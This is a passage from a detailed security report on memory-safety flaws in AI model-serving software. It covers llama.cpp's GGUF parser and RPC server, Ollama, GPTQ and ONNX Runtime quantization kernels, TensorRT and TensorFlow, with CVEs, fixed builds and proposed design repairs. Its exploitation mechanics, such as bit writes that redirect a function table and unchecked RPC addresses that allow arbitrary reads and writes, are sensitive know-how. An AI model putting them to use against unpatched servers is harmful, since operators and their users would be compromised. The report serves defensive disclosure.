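The three flaws are in successive steps of one calculation. The parser works out each tensor's size (CVE-2026-33298), adds up the sizes (CVE-2025-53630) and adds room for the records (CVE-2026-27940). A guard on one step doesn't protect the next. The July 2025 fix guarded only the middle step, although Mend.io's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists builds as far back as b1046 as vulnerable to the overflow in the last one. Vulnerability reports often describe one faulty expression and come with one test file, so a patch that rejects that file can easily look complete.

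When preparing b8146, the maintainers searched more widely. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8146* lists new overflow checks in the functions that create objects and tensors inside the reserved block, limits on strings and arrays, and a check of array sizes against the file size. The release also prevents a negative value for the number type from causing a read outside a table. It requires the Python tools to use a power-of-two alignment and adds a regression test for the `mem_size` overflow.

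Checking every multiplication and addition still wouldn't catch CVE-2025-49847, because the error comes from converting a correct size to a different type. When llama.cpp copies a token's text into a buffer, it compares the text's length with the available space. According to the llama.cpp advisory (2025), the code first converted the length to a signed 32-bit number. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, and a length one byte greater becomes −2,147,483,648. A negative length is smaller than any buffer, so the check passed and the program copied more than two gigabytes. The maintainers fixed this in b5662.

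llama.cpp builds b8146 and later include fixes for all these flaws. Programs that bundle their own copy of llama.cpp may use an older build, and their version numbers don't show which one. *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities*, a third-party tally, lists 13 CVE records for llama.cpp since 2024. All 13 have public exploits, but none appears in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

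### Six findings from an automated audit

On 15 May 2026 an anonymous account posted six more findings about llama.cpp's GGUF parsers to oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. The full text, archived as Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding them. It also notes that some already had partial safeguards.

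| Finding | Posted severity | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on the alignment value | Critical (9.1) | The rounding still works on 64-bit systems |
| Limits of about a billion on string length and array elements are too high | High (7.5) | The parser also checks how many bytes remain in the file |
| The Python reader accepts any number of dimensions | High (7.5) | The post claims only that memory runs out |
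| The parser mixes signed and unsigned counts | Medium | The post calls the problem theoretical |
| The parser doesn't check a metadata type when reading it | Medium | A later step rejects unknown types, though the post claims that arrays escape it |
| Possible division by zero | Medium | The parser already tests for zero |

The "critical" rating looks too high. The parser finds the start of the tensor data by rounding its position in the file up to the next multiple of the alignment value. According to the post, a very large alignment value gives a wrong result even on 64-bit systems, but the post's calculation uses 32 bits for a variable that has 64 on those systems. The parser would correctly round up to a position past the end of the file, find nothing to read, and most likely refuse to load the model. The posted test file demonstrates only the jump past the end of the file. The score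 is also wrong, since the CVSS vector given with it works out to 9.3.

The complaint about string limits is more reasonable, since loading a very long string can use up a small machine's memory. But the one-gigabyte limit does stop a file from supplying the two-gigabyte token needed to trigger CVE-2025-49847.

The post gives the same date for discovery and publication and mentions no contact with the maintainers. The archived email, listed under the account name 135266653 (2026), *Security Advisory*, links to no reply, and the maintainers don't seem to have responded publicly. Contacting them first might not have helped, since Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports that Cyera could not complete the disclosure process for ten other llama.cpp flaws. The post reports no attacks. It also lists no CVE numbers or fixed builds, so the findings may still apply to current builds.

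### Between Go and C++

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz trace the Ollama overflow that their team found before the Berlin contest to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text until it reaches a zero byte. `strcpy` has no parameter for the size of the destination, which in this case was a fixed-size C++ structure.

The limit on the length of a metadata value existed only in the C++ definition of the structure. The Go code therefore did not reject a 300-character value, and the C++ code relied on the Go code to check the length.

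In *Ollama Remote Code Execution*, Paul Gerste describes a very similar `strcpy`, which he found while auditing Ollama for the security company Sonar. It copied a metadata string into a 32-byte field. Gerste thought it would be of little use to an attacker because the program did nothing dangerous with the data stored after the field. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz expected the bug they found to lead to code execution, so these may be two different bugs, or they and Gerste may have judged the same one differently.

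Gerste then found a more useful flaw in the code for mllama, a type of Llama model that also handles images. The model file gives the number of layers and, in a separate field, lists which ones are "intermediate". The C++ code created a list with one true-or-false entry per layer and set the entry for each intermediate layer to true. It never checked that the layer numbers were within the list, so a file could declare 40 layers and name layer 5,000,000 as intermediate, making the code write outside the list without any integer overflow.

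C++ packs such lists so that each entry takes up one bit, so each bad layer number set one bit beyond the list to 1. The numbers have 32 bits and could therefore reach about 512 MiB of memory. The code never changed a 1 back to 0, so an attacker could write any value they chose only where memory held zeros.

That was enough to execute code. Ollama kept a table of function addresses near the list and called certain entries only if they were not zero. Gerste filled in one of these entries, which had been unused and so was zero. This redirected the program, and from there he could run commands.

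Gerste's exploit worked on a copy of Ollama that he had compiled himself, which always loads at the same address. Official releases load at a random address, and an attacker has little chance to discover it before Ollama parses the model. Gerste believes a different exploit could overcome this, but he did not write one. He presented the flaw at the Hack.lu conference in October 2025, in a talk called *Lethal Language Models*.

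Ollama's developers removed the vulnerable code when they rewrote the mllama code in Go for version 0.7.0. They released that version on 13 May 2025, two days before Gerste reported the problem. He gives no CVE number and mentions no attacks.

### The same counts in memory-safe code

Go's bounds checks would have stopped Gerste's bit changes, but bad counts can still bring down a server. CVE-2026-65315 is such a flaw in Ollama's own GGUF parser, which is written in Go. According to Rapid7, the parser reads string lengths, dimension counts and array counts from the file and allocates memory for them without first checking them against how much of the file is left.

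Go's ordinary arithmetic wraps silently, as in C. But when a program allocates a slice, Go multiplies the number of elements by their size and checks the result. If the result is larger than Go can allocate, the program stops with an error. If it is very large but within that limit, the program may run out of memory. Neither case leaves the program writing past the end of a buffer that is too small.

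The crash stops the whole server, including other users' requests. Web servers written in Go often catch an error in one request and continue serving the others, but they can't catch an out-of-memory failure. Ollama's safeguard also misses the other error, probably because the parser runs separately from the code that the safeguard covers. Rapid7 mentions no attacks. It names an affected version of the source code but no fixed release, so operators should treat the flaw as unpatched and restrict who can upload or pull models.

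C++ code can stop in a similar way if its developers add assertions, which are tests that end the program when a condition is false. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) lists an assertion in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that an attacker can trigger in builds up to b5693. The record rates the harm to confidentiality as high and to availability as none. These ratings appear to be reversed, since a crash mainly affects availability.

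Unlike Go, Rust checks arithmetic for overflow, but by default only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. There, an overflow stops the program, while in release builds the result wraps. A contributor to Candle, Hugging Face's machine learning library in Rust, found that its GGUF loader multiplied tensor dimensions without guarding against wrapping and then reserved memory for the result. pjdurden (2026), in *fix(gguf): bound tensor size against file before allocating*, treats the problem as a way to crash the program, not to corrupt its memory. This is fair as long as the wrong size stays within safe Rust code.

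Candle's developers had limited string lengths, array lengths and tensor counts in an earlier change, but they missed the tensor data, much as llama.cpp's maintainers had missed `mem_size`. pjdurden proposed checked arithmetic, which returns an error when a result doesn't fit, and a check of the tensor data's size against the bytes left in the file. On 32-bit machines, the first draft of this fix would have truncated a 64-bit size to 32 bits and reserved too little memory. pjdurden corrected this after an automated review.

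Meanwhile, Candle's developers merged a size check from elsewhere, but that check still calculated the size with arithmetic that wraps on overflow. pjdurden then reduced the proposal to the checked arithmetic alone. The proposal was still open in mid-June 2026, with no CVE number and no mention of attacks.

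## Bad indices and sizes in quantization kernels and conversion tools

The overflows in llama.cpp's parser gave the program a wrong size. A model file with correct sizes and complete tensors can still cause an out-of-bounds read if two of its tensors are incompatible. Quantized layers are especially prone to this because they spread one set of weights over several tensors. A kernel, a compiled routine that does the arithmetic on a GPU or CPU, recombines these tensors and uses values from some to locate data in others.

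### One layer with the bytes counted

GPTQ, a common quantization method, gives each group of weights its own scale, much as Q8_0 does for its blocks, but keeps the scales in a separate tensor. Another tensor holds the zero points, which are the packed numbers that stand for a weight of zero. The kernel recovers each weight with the formula given in ONNX's *DequantizeLinear*, part of the specification of the open model format ONNX:

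weight = (packed number − zero point) × scale

A packed number of 11, a zero point of 8 and a scale of 0.02 give a weight of 0.06.

For a layer with 128 input columns, 256 outputs and groups of 32 columns, the GPTQ code in vLLM divides the columns by the group size to get 128 / 32 = 4 scales per output. At two bytes per scale, one group's scales for all 256 outputs take up 512 bytes, and the whole scale tensor takes up 2,048 bytes.

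GPTQ can also process columns in order of importance, in which case a group's columns are no longer adjacent. The file then supplies a group index for each column, `g_idx`, which should be from 0 to 3 in this layer. The kernel multiplies this index by 512 to find the group's scales.

| Case | Size of the scales tensor | Bytes the kernel reads | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct file | 2,048 | 0 to 2,047 | None |
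| Only 2 scales per output | 1,024 | 0 to 2,047 | The last 1,024 bytes |
| One column has group index 9 | 2,048 | 0 to 2,047 and 4,608 to 5,119 | 512 bytes, starting 2,560 past the end |

A parser that checks tensors one at a time accepts all three files, because a tensor with two rows of scales is a normal tensor and 9 is a normal integer. To reject the bad ones, the parser has to compare the number of scales with the number of groups and check that every group index is at least 0 and less than the number of groups. It also has to check the zero points this way, since the kernel looks them up with the same index. ONNX requires scales and zero points to have the same shape.

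Unlike in the Ollama flaw, the attacker doesn't get the stray bytes back directly, because the kernel uses them as a scale. If the bytes are the characters "Hi", the kernel reads them as the F16 number 2,704, and the weight of 0.06 becomes 8,112. An attacker would have to work out the original bytes from the model's distorted answers, and none of the advisories in this section demonstrates that. Wrong answers or a crash are more likely.

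A program can also prevent a bad index from causing an out-of-bounds access by not using it as an address. For models with reordered columns, vLLM's ExLlama kernels sort the columns by group index and keep only the resulting order. Sorting 128 columns always gives positions from 0 to 127, so a bad group index of 9 would put a column in the wrong place but would not make the kernel read outside the scales.

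### The CanSecWest talk and the GPTQModel flaw

At the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, Keys presented flaws of this kind in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX and quantization tools. The talk's abstract groups them under "extent disagreement", "cardinality mismatch" and "invalid index domains" without defining the terms. Extent disagreement presumably means a tensor is shorter than another field implies. The file with two scales per output looks like a cardinality mismatch, and the group index of 9 is outside its valid domain.

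Keys refers to assigned CVEs and merged fixes, but the abstract doesn't list them, so it gives little idea of how common the flaws are. It does offer a method for testing suspected flaws. An auditor first finds a suspicious line in the source code, then shows that a model file can get past the loader and reach it, then that the compiled code reads outside its buffer, and only then what harm follows. Keys also ran matched negative controls, which would typically be files that differ from the malformed ones only in having fields that agree. If only the malformed file causes a failure, that points to the mismatch as the cause.

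The abstract names one case, in GPTQModel, ModelCloud's library for quantizing and running models. Keys traced values from a model file to an out-of-bounds read of GPU memory in the library's dequantization code, which is written in the Triton language. This is very probably the flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) describes as an out-of-bounds read through `g_idx` in the same component. It affects versions 7.0 to 7.2.0, and ModelCloud fixed it in 7.3.0.

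OSV gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 2.1, while OffSeq's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026) shows 5.3 for the same vector. OSV's score is apparently lower because only demonstration code is public. In early December 2026, OffSeq listed public exploit code but no reported attacks. Beyond fixing this flaw, ModelCloud has since strengthened its validation of model files in version 7.11.0, according to the release notes in its *GPT-QModel*.

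### The same mistakes in TensorFlow

Google's machine learning library TensorFlow had several such flaws in 2021. Its `Dequantize` operator takes two lists, `min_range` and `max_range`, which give the real values at the ends of the quantized range. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29582 Detail*, the operator read the lists in parallel without checking that they had the same shape. If one list has four entries and the other has one, a program that steps through both reads three numbers past the end of the shorter list. The developers fixed this in version 2.5.0 and in updates to four older release lines.

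`QuantizedMul`, which multiplies quantized tensors, had a simpler flaw (CVE-2021-29535). It expected four single-number tensors describing the ranges of its inputs and read the first element of each. According to the vulnerability database AVID, a caller could supply an empty tensor, which has no first element. Version 2.5.0 fixed this flaw too.

Later advisories describe more unchecked arguments in the same few operators. In late 2021, the developers fixed an out-of-bounds read in `QuantizeAndDequantize` (CVE-2021-41205), which AVID places in the code that predicts the output's shape. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3082* (2026), a new listing of CVE-2022-21726, says `Dequantize` did not fully check the axis, or dimension, its ranges applied to. An axis flaw in `QuantizeAndDequantize` (CVE-2023-25668) followed in 2023. Corgea's *TensorFlow has a heap out-of-buffer read vulnerability in the QuantizeAndDequantize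 operation* rates it 9.8 and mentions code execution, but that score seems too high for a flaw that only reads memory.

*PYSEC-2026-972* (OSV, 2026) describes CVE-2022-29212, a flaw that made TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices, crash when loading some legitimate models from TensorFlow's own converter. The code assumed that quantization scales were always below 1. TensorFlow 2.12.0 and later contain fixes for all of these flaws, and the advisories report no attacks.

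### Checks that came late in ONNX Runtime

ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's engine for running ONNX models. Its `MatMulNBits` operator multiplies by a matrix of quantized weights. The operator's inputs include the packed weights, scales, zero points and optionally a group index. Until about May 2025, neither the ordinary version nor the one for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, checked these inputs. ONNX Runtime's *Update MatMulBNits spec and Add Input Checks* added a function that compares their shapes. It also deprecated the group index because the index made models neither smaller nor faster, but kept the code for old models that have one.

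A group index with the right shape can still contain out-of-range values. About a year later, ONNX Runtime's *Validate g_idx values in MatMulNBits to prevent OOB read* added a check on these values, which the 4-bit kernels had been using unchecked as positions in the scales and zero points. The 8-bit CUDA kernel lacked the same check until around August 2026. ONNX Runtime's *Validate MatMulNBits 8-bit g_idx bounds on CUDA* rejects bad values before the kernel starts, and the kernel now also forces each index into the valid range. A companion change, ONNX Runtime's *Validate GatherBlockQuantized CUDA indices bounds*, checks the indices for an operator that looks up entries in a quantized table.

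The shape check ran too late. When ONNX Runtime loads a model, it rearranges the weights into a faster layout, a step called pre-packing. This step used the layer's stated dimensions to calculate how many bytes to read, but never compared them with the tensor. The 2025 check would have caught a short tensor, but it ran only when the model processed its first input, after the out-of-bounds read. By then, the engine also no longer passed the original tensor to the check. An attacker therefore only needed to get someone to load a mismatched model. Around July 2026, ONNX Runtime's *Validate B/scales/zero_points shape in MatMulNBits::PrePack* moved the comparison to the start of pre-packing, so that such a model fails to load.

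None of these five changes has a CVE number, so a scanner that matches CVE records can't flag an old copy. Their descriptions contain no reference to attacks or to the first releases that include the changes. A release built from code later than August 2026 should have all five.

### Why kernels leave out the checks

Like C and C++, CUDA has no built-in memory checks, which *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) attributes to performance. PyTorch turns off its checks on sparse tensors by default for the same reason, according to GCVE's *GHSA-MCMC-2M55-J8JJ* (2026).

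The time it takes to check group indices in a model file is a weak excuse for not checking them. They don't change between requests, so the server can check them once, when it loads the model. Indices that arrive with each request are harder to check because they may already be in GPU memory. The server then has to copy them back to CPU memory or run an extra kernel to inspect them, and wait for the result.

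Developers also assume that other code has done the checking, and separate versions of one operator can end up with different checks. In ONNX Runtime's operator for finding repeated phrases in generated text, the CPU version checked only that token IDs were not too large, and the GPU version did not check them. According to the change shown on SemanticDiff, a model with negative token IDs could therefore make the program write before the start of a buffer. The fix makes both versions check the upper and lower limits.

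Strict checks can also break working models. Many layers add a list of numbers called a bias to their outputs, and two of ONNX Runtime's quantized operators read past the end of a bias that was too short. The fix, *Fix oob bias access for MatMulIntegerToFloat and DynamicQuantizeMatMul*, checks only the number of elements, because some existing models may store the bias as a table with one row. An earlier shape rule for a different operator had rejected working models, and the developers had to relax it. Checking the number of elements is enough here because the kernel reads exactly that many consecutive numbers.

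AI-generated code can also omit length checks. *KernelArmor* (2026) reports an AI-optimized CUDA kernel that reads a bias eight numbers at a time without checking its length. If the bias had 12 numbers, the second read would go four numbers past the end.

Another of its examples is a training kernel that takes a list of positions in a cache. If 0 appears twice in the list, two groups of GPU threads use the same cache entry at once, and one can clear the entry before the other reads it. A range check would not have helped because every access is in bounds, and NVIDIA's checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, does not currently detect the conflict.

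### Why a GPU may read past a buffer without crashing

A long over-read on a CPU usually reaches unmapped memory and crashes the program. On a GPU, an out-of-bounds access may pass from one valid allocation into another without touching unmapped memory, as *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) explains. *CuFuzz* (2026) adds that these errors often go undetected because GPUs lack robust hardware error reporting.

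PyTorch, which both vLLM and GPTQModel use, makes a crash even less likely because it normally requests GPU memory in chunks of at least 2 MiB and divides them among small tensors. In the worked example, group index 9 points only 2,560 bytes past the scales, which is probably inside the same chunk. The kernel would then read part of another tensor or leftover data and finish normally, so a test that only checks for crashes would miss the flaw.

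vLLM had a flaw, CVE-2026-53923, that exposed old GPU memory with no out-of-bounds access. Its kernels for GGUF models reserved the full space for the expanded weights without clearing it, then passed the number of elements on as a 32-bit value. For a matrix of 65,537 rows and 65,536 columns, the count would wrap to 65,536, so the kernel would fill the first row and leave old data in all the others.

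According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), that data may come from other users' requests, and it enters the model's calculations without any warning. The flaw affects versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* lists 0.23.1rc0 as the fixed version. Neither entry reports attacks. Operators should upgrade to at least 0.27.0, which also fixes an index overflow that can mix up users' inputs, described in Red Hat's *Bug 2515383 (CVE-2026-73558)* (2026).

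Clearing the memory first would have prevented the leak, but the answers would still have been wrong. ONNX Runtime had a similar fault on CPUs, where it skipped the conversion for blocks of 512 weights. It had already filled the output with zeros, so users got a useless result but not anyone else's data. ONNX Runtime now rejects models that use blocks of this size.

### Conversion tools

Model conversion programs read the same untrusted files, often on a developer's machine or a build server. ONNX's version converter, which updates old models to newer versions of the format, did not check that the inputs to a matrix multiplication had at least two dimensions. With a one-dimensional input, it looked up a second dimension that did not exist. NVD's *CVE-2026-63632 Detail* lists versions from 1.3.0 up to but not including 1.22.0 as affected.

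This code runs on ordinary processors, but its errors are just as easy to miss. GitLab's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026) notes that release builds show no sign of the error, and that a sanitizer revealed a 16-byte read past a 48-byte block. A read that short seldom goes outside the memory the program already holds. Version 1.22.0 should also be free of CVE-2026-14647, a read error in ONNX's shape calculations that OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) lists for versions up to 1.21.x. Neither record mentions attacks, but exploit code for CVE-2026-14647 is public.

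The flaw in NVIDIA's TensorRT is more dangerous because it is an out-of-bounds write. TensorRT optimizes models for NVIDIA GPUs, and its ONNX parser copied data into a fixed-length heap buffer without properly checking the data's length. An attacker who persuades someone to open a malicious model can run code with the privileges of the program that opens it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The Initiative published the flaw on 24 August 2026, four months after reporting it. It mentions no attacks, and NVIDIA has released an update.

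## Memory access through llama.cpp's remote computation server

llama.cpp's optional remote procedure call (RPC) server runs functions at the request of another computer. It is more exposed than a program that loads a model file because the other computer sends it memory addresses directly. A model file gives each tensor's position as an offset, and the program loading it calculates the address.

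### What the server is for

A model too large for one computer's memory may fit into the combined memory of two or three. One machine runs llama.cpp as usual and acts as the client. The others run the RPC server and lend their processors or GPUs. llama.cpp's *ggml : add RPC backend*, the change that introduced the feature in May 2024, describes a client-side component that forwards all its operations to a server, which runs them on an ordinary CPU or GPU backend. (ggml is the tensor library inside llama.cpp.)

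Two defaults limit who is at risk. Developers have to enable the server when they compile llama.cpp, and by default it accepts connections only from its own machine. To share work between machines, operators change the second default. Arm's *Configure the worker nodes*, a tutorial for rented Amazon machines, tells readers to start servers that listen on every network interface and to let only trusted addresses through the firewall.

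The first default matters less than it did because Debian users no longer need to compile the client component or the server. Christian (July 2026) announced in *Bug#1130261* that Debian's packages now include both.

### Addresses in the protocol

*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) describes the format of each message as a one-byte command, an eight-byte length and then the content. The server has no login, so anyone who can connect can send commands.

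Before sending any weights, the client requests a buffer of a certain size. The server reserves one and returns the memory address of its own record of that buffer, and this address identifies the buffer in later requests. The client also requests the start of the buffer's data area and receives another real memory address. The client then assigns each tensor a position in that area, calculates its address and puts the address in the tensor's description.

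Suppose the data area begins at address 50,000 and is 4,096 bytes long, so it ends at 54,096. A tensor of 1,000 four-byte numbers fits at 50,000. At 50,200 it would run 104 bytes past the end, and at 49,000 it would start outside the buffer. Nothing in the protocol prevents a client from sending either of the bad addresses, or one that has nothing to do with the buffer. The server has to catch them, and it has to check the other fields in the description too:

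| Field | Meaning | What the server has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | The buffer that holds the tensor | The server created this buffer and has not released it |
| `data` | The address of the first number | The whole tensor lies between the buffer's start and end |
| `type` | The number format | The format exists |
| `ne` | The number of entries in each dimension | The counts are possible and give the right size |
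| `op`, `op_params` | The operation to run and its settings | The operation exists and the settings suit these tensors |

The replies are themselves a weakness because they reveal addresses that ASLR is supposed to hide. Rohlf also found that the server tried to reserve as much memory as the client declared for a variable-length message, so a very large declared size could exhaust the server's memory.

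### The first repairs, in 2024

In August 2024, three months after the feature appeared, the maintainers added checks for several fields that the server had not validated. The most serious flaw, CVE-2024-42479, let a client write to any address. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) lists a severity score of 9.8. GCVE's *CVE-2024-42478* covers the matching flaw in the command that reads a tensor back, and links to the commit that fixed it. In both cases, the server used the address in `data` without checking that it was inside the buffer named in the request.

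In CVE-2024-42477, the server used the value of `type` as a position in a table of number formats without checking that the position was within the table, so a bad value could make the server read past the table's end. Archibald had described the same mistake in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) lists b3561 as the fixed build, the same build INCIBE lists for the write flaw. None of the three records mentions attacks.

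The new address checks applied to two commands, one that stores a tensor's data and one that retrieves it. In July 2025 Rohlf found that these commands and the copy command could also crash the server if a client left out the buffer. Rohlf, posting as struct (2025) in *GGML*, added a test for missing buffers to all three, and the maintainers merged it. The command that runs the model's arithmetic had no such test.

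### CVE-2026-34159: a tensor with no buffer

To run part of a model, the client sends a computation graph, which is a list of tensors and the operations that connect them. Every tensor in it should either lie inside a buffer that the server owns or have no address.

The function that unpacks these descriptions, `deserialize_tensor`, checked the address against the buffer's limits only when the buffer field was not 0. Otherwise, it kept the client's address unchecked. The code in the GitHub advisory shows that an unrecognised buffer had the same effect, because the function first replaced it with 0. The arithmetic routines then used the unchecked address.

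A client could therefore read and write any part of the server's memory, and the advisory's reporter showed that this was enough to run commands. The flaw had existed since the first version. The reporter considers it worse than the 2024 flaws because one graph can both read and write memory, while each of the earlier flaws allowed only one or the other through its command.

NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* gives b8492 as the fixed build. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) records that demonstration code exists but mentions no attacks using it.

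The first fix rejected every graph that contained a tensor without a buffer, which broke the server for people who split a model across several machines. Ordinary clients also send 0 in the buffer field for tensors in their own CPU memory, which is probably why the original code allowed it. But clients still sent the real address of such a tensor, which is meaningless on another machine, so the server couldn't distinguish ordinary requests from attacks.

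The follow-up *rpc : proper handling of data pointers to CPU buffers* (rgerganov, 2026) also changed the client. For a tensor outside the server's buffers, the client now sends 0 as the address too, so the server can validate what it receives. The maintainers merged the change on 27 March 2026. One user who had rebuilt only the server kept getting errors until the client was also rebuilt.

### Graphs that outlast their buffers

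The server can also store a graph and run it again later, but it did not ensure that all the graph's buffers still existed each time. A client could release a buffer between two runs. The next run would then use memory that might already hold something else, which is a use-after-free.

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* lists builds before b8585 as affected and rates the flaw 9.2. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026), VulnCheck published the CVE record on 21 August 2026 and withdrew it on 2 September, so the CVE number is no longer valid. Before the withdrawal, the record listed no known exploitation. The history gives no reason for the withdrawal. Issuers withdraw numbers for duplicates as well as for mistakes, so this is weak evidence that the flaw was not real. Operators of older builds should still upgrade, since scanners will probably not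 warn them.

### CVE-2026-78147: unchecked operations

The March 2026 fixes dealt with where a tensor's data is. A tensor's description also contains a number for the operation to run and a set of parameters for it. The server should accept only operations that exist, with parameters that are valid for the tensors involved. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a server that checks neither, so a tensor with a valid address can still specify an invalid operation or invalid parameters.

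The record lists scores of 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.3 under CVSS 3.1, both on the assumption that the harm is limited. It lists no fixed build and no attacks. GitHub automatically closed the report for inactivity, so operators should treat the flaw as unpatched.

The same happened to the report of CVE-2026-86317, where impossible element counts trigger an assertion that stops the server. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* lists llama.cpp up to 0.4.0 as affected (the project now uses version numbers as well as build numbers). Debian's *CVE-2026-78148* covers a crash in the code that runs graphs. A proposed fix for that crash was still waiting for approval in August 2026. Debian marked its own packages as vulnerable to both shortly after it began including the RPC server in them. Neither entry mentions attacks.

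### CVE-2026-137567: a tensor with no elements

VulnCheck disclosed the most recent of these flaws on 26 November 2026. It is in the command that copies one tensor to another on the server. The server should check that every byte it is about to write lies inside the destination buffer, but it skipped this check when the destination tensor had zero elements.

Skipping the check can let the server write outside the buffer, even though an empty tensor takes up no space. The amount of data copied evidently depends on the source tensor, since otherwise there would be nothing to write. In the earlier example, an empty destination at address 49,000 and a 500-byte source would make the server write from 49,000 to 49,500, entirely before the start of the buffer. The official description, as copied in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), mentions destinations below the buffer's start and gives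 a crash or code execution as the result.

Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, lists builds b11450 to b12657 as affected and b12658, released on 24 November, as fixed. The affected builds are all later than the March 2026 repairs, so the flaw was introduced after the maintainers had already worked on the same code. Faisal gives it a severity score of 9.8, and ThreatRoundup gives it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. As of 27 November, there were no reported attacks or public exploit code.

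Faisal also writes that, according to an unnamed analysis, this is the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks, but does not identify the other two. Installing the newest available build would be more sensible than stopping at b12658.

### More checks or a different protocol

The server could avoid much of this by never accepting an address. The client would refer to a buffer by an opaque handle, a number that has meaning only in a table on the server, and give the tensor's position as an offset into that buffer. It would send "buffer 7, offset 2,000" instead of "address 52,000", and the server would look up buffer 7 and calculate the address itself.

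Rohlf wrote part of the proposed change in 2025. It gives each buffer a random number and keeps the numbers in a lookup table. Searching the table takes the same time on average however many buffers there are, so speed is not much of an objection. llama.cpp doesn't seem to have adopted the change. The GitHub advisory, based on tests in February 2026, still describes raw addresses with no table in between, and in the November description clients still learn where buffers begin.

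Rohlf acknowledges that using random numbers for buffers would not have been enough. Addresses also leak through `data` and `view_src`, a field for tensors that share another tensor's data. As long as the client calculates tensor addresses, the server has to reveal where each buffer starts. A full repair would also replace `data` and `view_src`.

| Flaw | Probable effect of handles and offsets |
|---|---|
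| Any address accepted (CVE-2024-42478, CVE-2024-42479) | The client can't name an address, but the server must still check the offset |
| Buffer 0 (CVE-2026-34159) | Prevented, since without a buffer there is no address to calculate |
| Buffer released between runs | Prevented if the server looks up the handle again on every run |
| Empty destination (CVE-2026-137567) | Prevented if the server checks the offset even for empty tensors |
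| Bad type or operation (CVE-2024-42477, CVE-2026-78147) | None |

The server would still have to check offsets in a way that can't overflow. It can do this by first testing that the tensor is no larger than the buffer, and then that

offset ≤ buffer size − tensor size

The main reason to replace addresses with handles in the protocol is that a forgotten check would do less harm. Currently, a skipped check leaves the server with a usable pointer that an attacker chose. If clients sent handles instead, the server would have no pointer to use when a buffer was missing, and its ordinary replies would no longer reveal the memory layout. The repairs made since 2024 are further evidence for the change, because each closed one route and left or later reopened another. Old clients would stop working with new servers, but the March 2026 repair already required people to rebuild both.

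With handles, the server would still need to check the type, the element counts and the operation. Handles also would not add a login, so anyone who could reach the server could still use its processor and memory.

### The maintainers' warning and the replies to it

llama.cpp's maintainers have never presented the RPC server as secure. The README in llama.cpp calls it a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and tells users never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. In April 2025 Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, added a similar warning to the project's security policy. By July of that year, according to Rohlf, the maintainers had stopped issuing advisories for flaws in the server until they had more confidence in it.

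The maintainers did publish an advisory for CVE-2026-34159. Its reporter had first gone to CERT/CC, which closed the case, and then argued to the maintainers that the flaw deserved attention whatever the policy covered. The reporter's reasons were that the RPC server is part of the official build system, that people use it in production, and that it should be expected to be exposed to a network because its purpose is to connect machines. The reporter quotes the policy as telling users not to use the RPC backend at all, but the instruction in llama.cpp's policy file applies only to untrusted networks, which is a more reasonable request.

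Rohlf agrees with the maintainers that nobody should put the server on a public interface until it has a login and a sounder design. Faisal is concerned about private networks, which are often broader than their operators realise. An attacker who has broken into any machine on such a network can connect to the RPC server directly.

The README's warning is good advice, and an operator who lets only the client machine connect avoids most of the danger. But the warning is a weaker reason to leave flaws out of the advisory process. People who install the server from a Debian package or follow a tutorial may never see the README, and they depend on published records to learn that they need a newer build.

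## Memory errors triggered by ordinary requests and saved state

An attacker who cannot upload a model or reach an RPC server may still be able to send prompts, pictures and video links to a model server. Public services accept these inputs from almost anyone, so a flaw in the code that handles them can expose a server to many more attackers than a flaw in model loading.

### Text and the numbers sent with it

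The tokenizer turns a prompt into a list of tokens. In llama.cpp, the calling code provides an array for the tokens and specifies its capacity, which the tokenizer compares with the number of tokens before copying them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-52566* attributes a heap overflow to this comparison, which mixed signed and unsigned numbers.

NVD's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) classifies the flaw as a signed-to-unsigned conversion error. In 32 bits, that kind of conversion turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so a capacity of −1 would be treated as room for about four billion tokens. The opposite conversion, which caused CVE-2025-49847, makes a count above 2,147,483,647 negative and therefore smaller than any capacity. This opposite conversion seems more likely here, because llama.cpp's tokenizer now returns an error when the count exceeds that limit.

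If so, an attack needs a prompt of about two gigabytes, since a token usually covers at least one character. Few servers would accept a prompt that large over a network, which may be why OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) bases its score of 8.6 on a local attack that needs a user's help. The records list no special setting that the flaw requires. The maintainers fixed it in build b5721, and CISA noted demonstration code but no attacks.

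Requests also contain settings, including numbers that the server uses as positions in memory. When a conversation reaches the maximum number of tokens the model can consider (its context), llama.cpp's server can discard some tokens and move the later ones forward. A client can choose how many to discard with the `n_discard` setting. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), the server never checked whether this number was negative.

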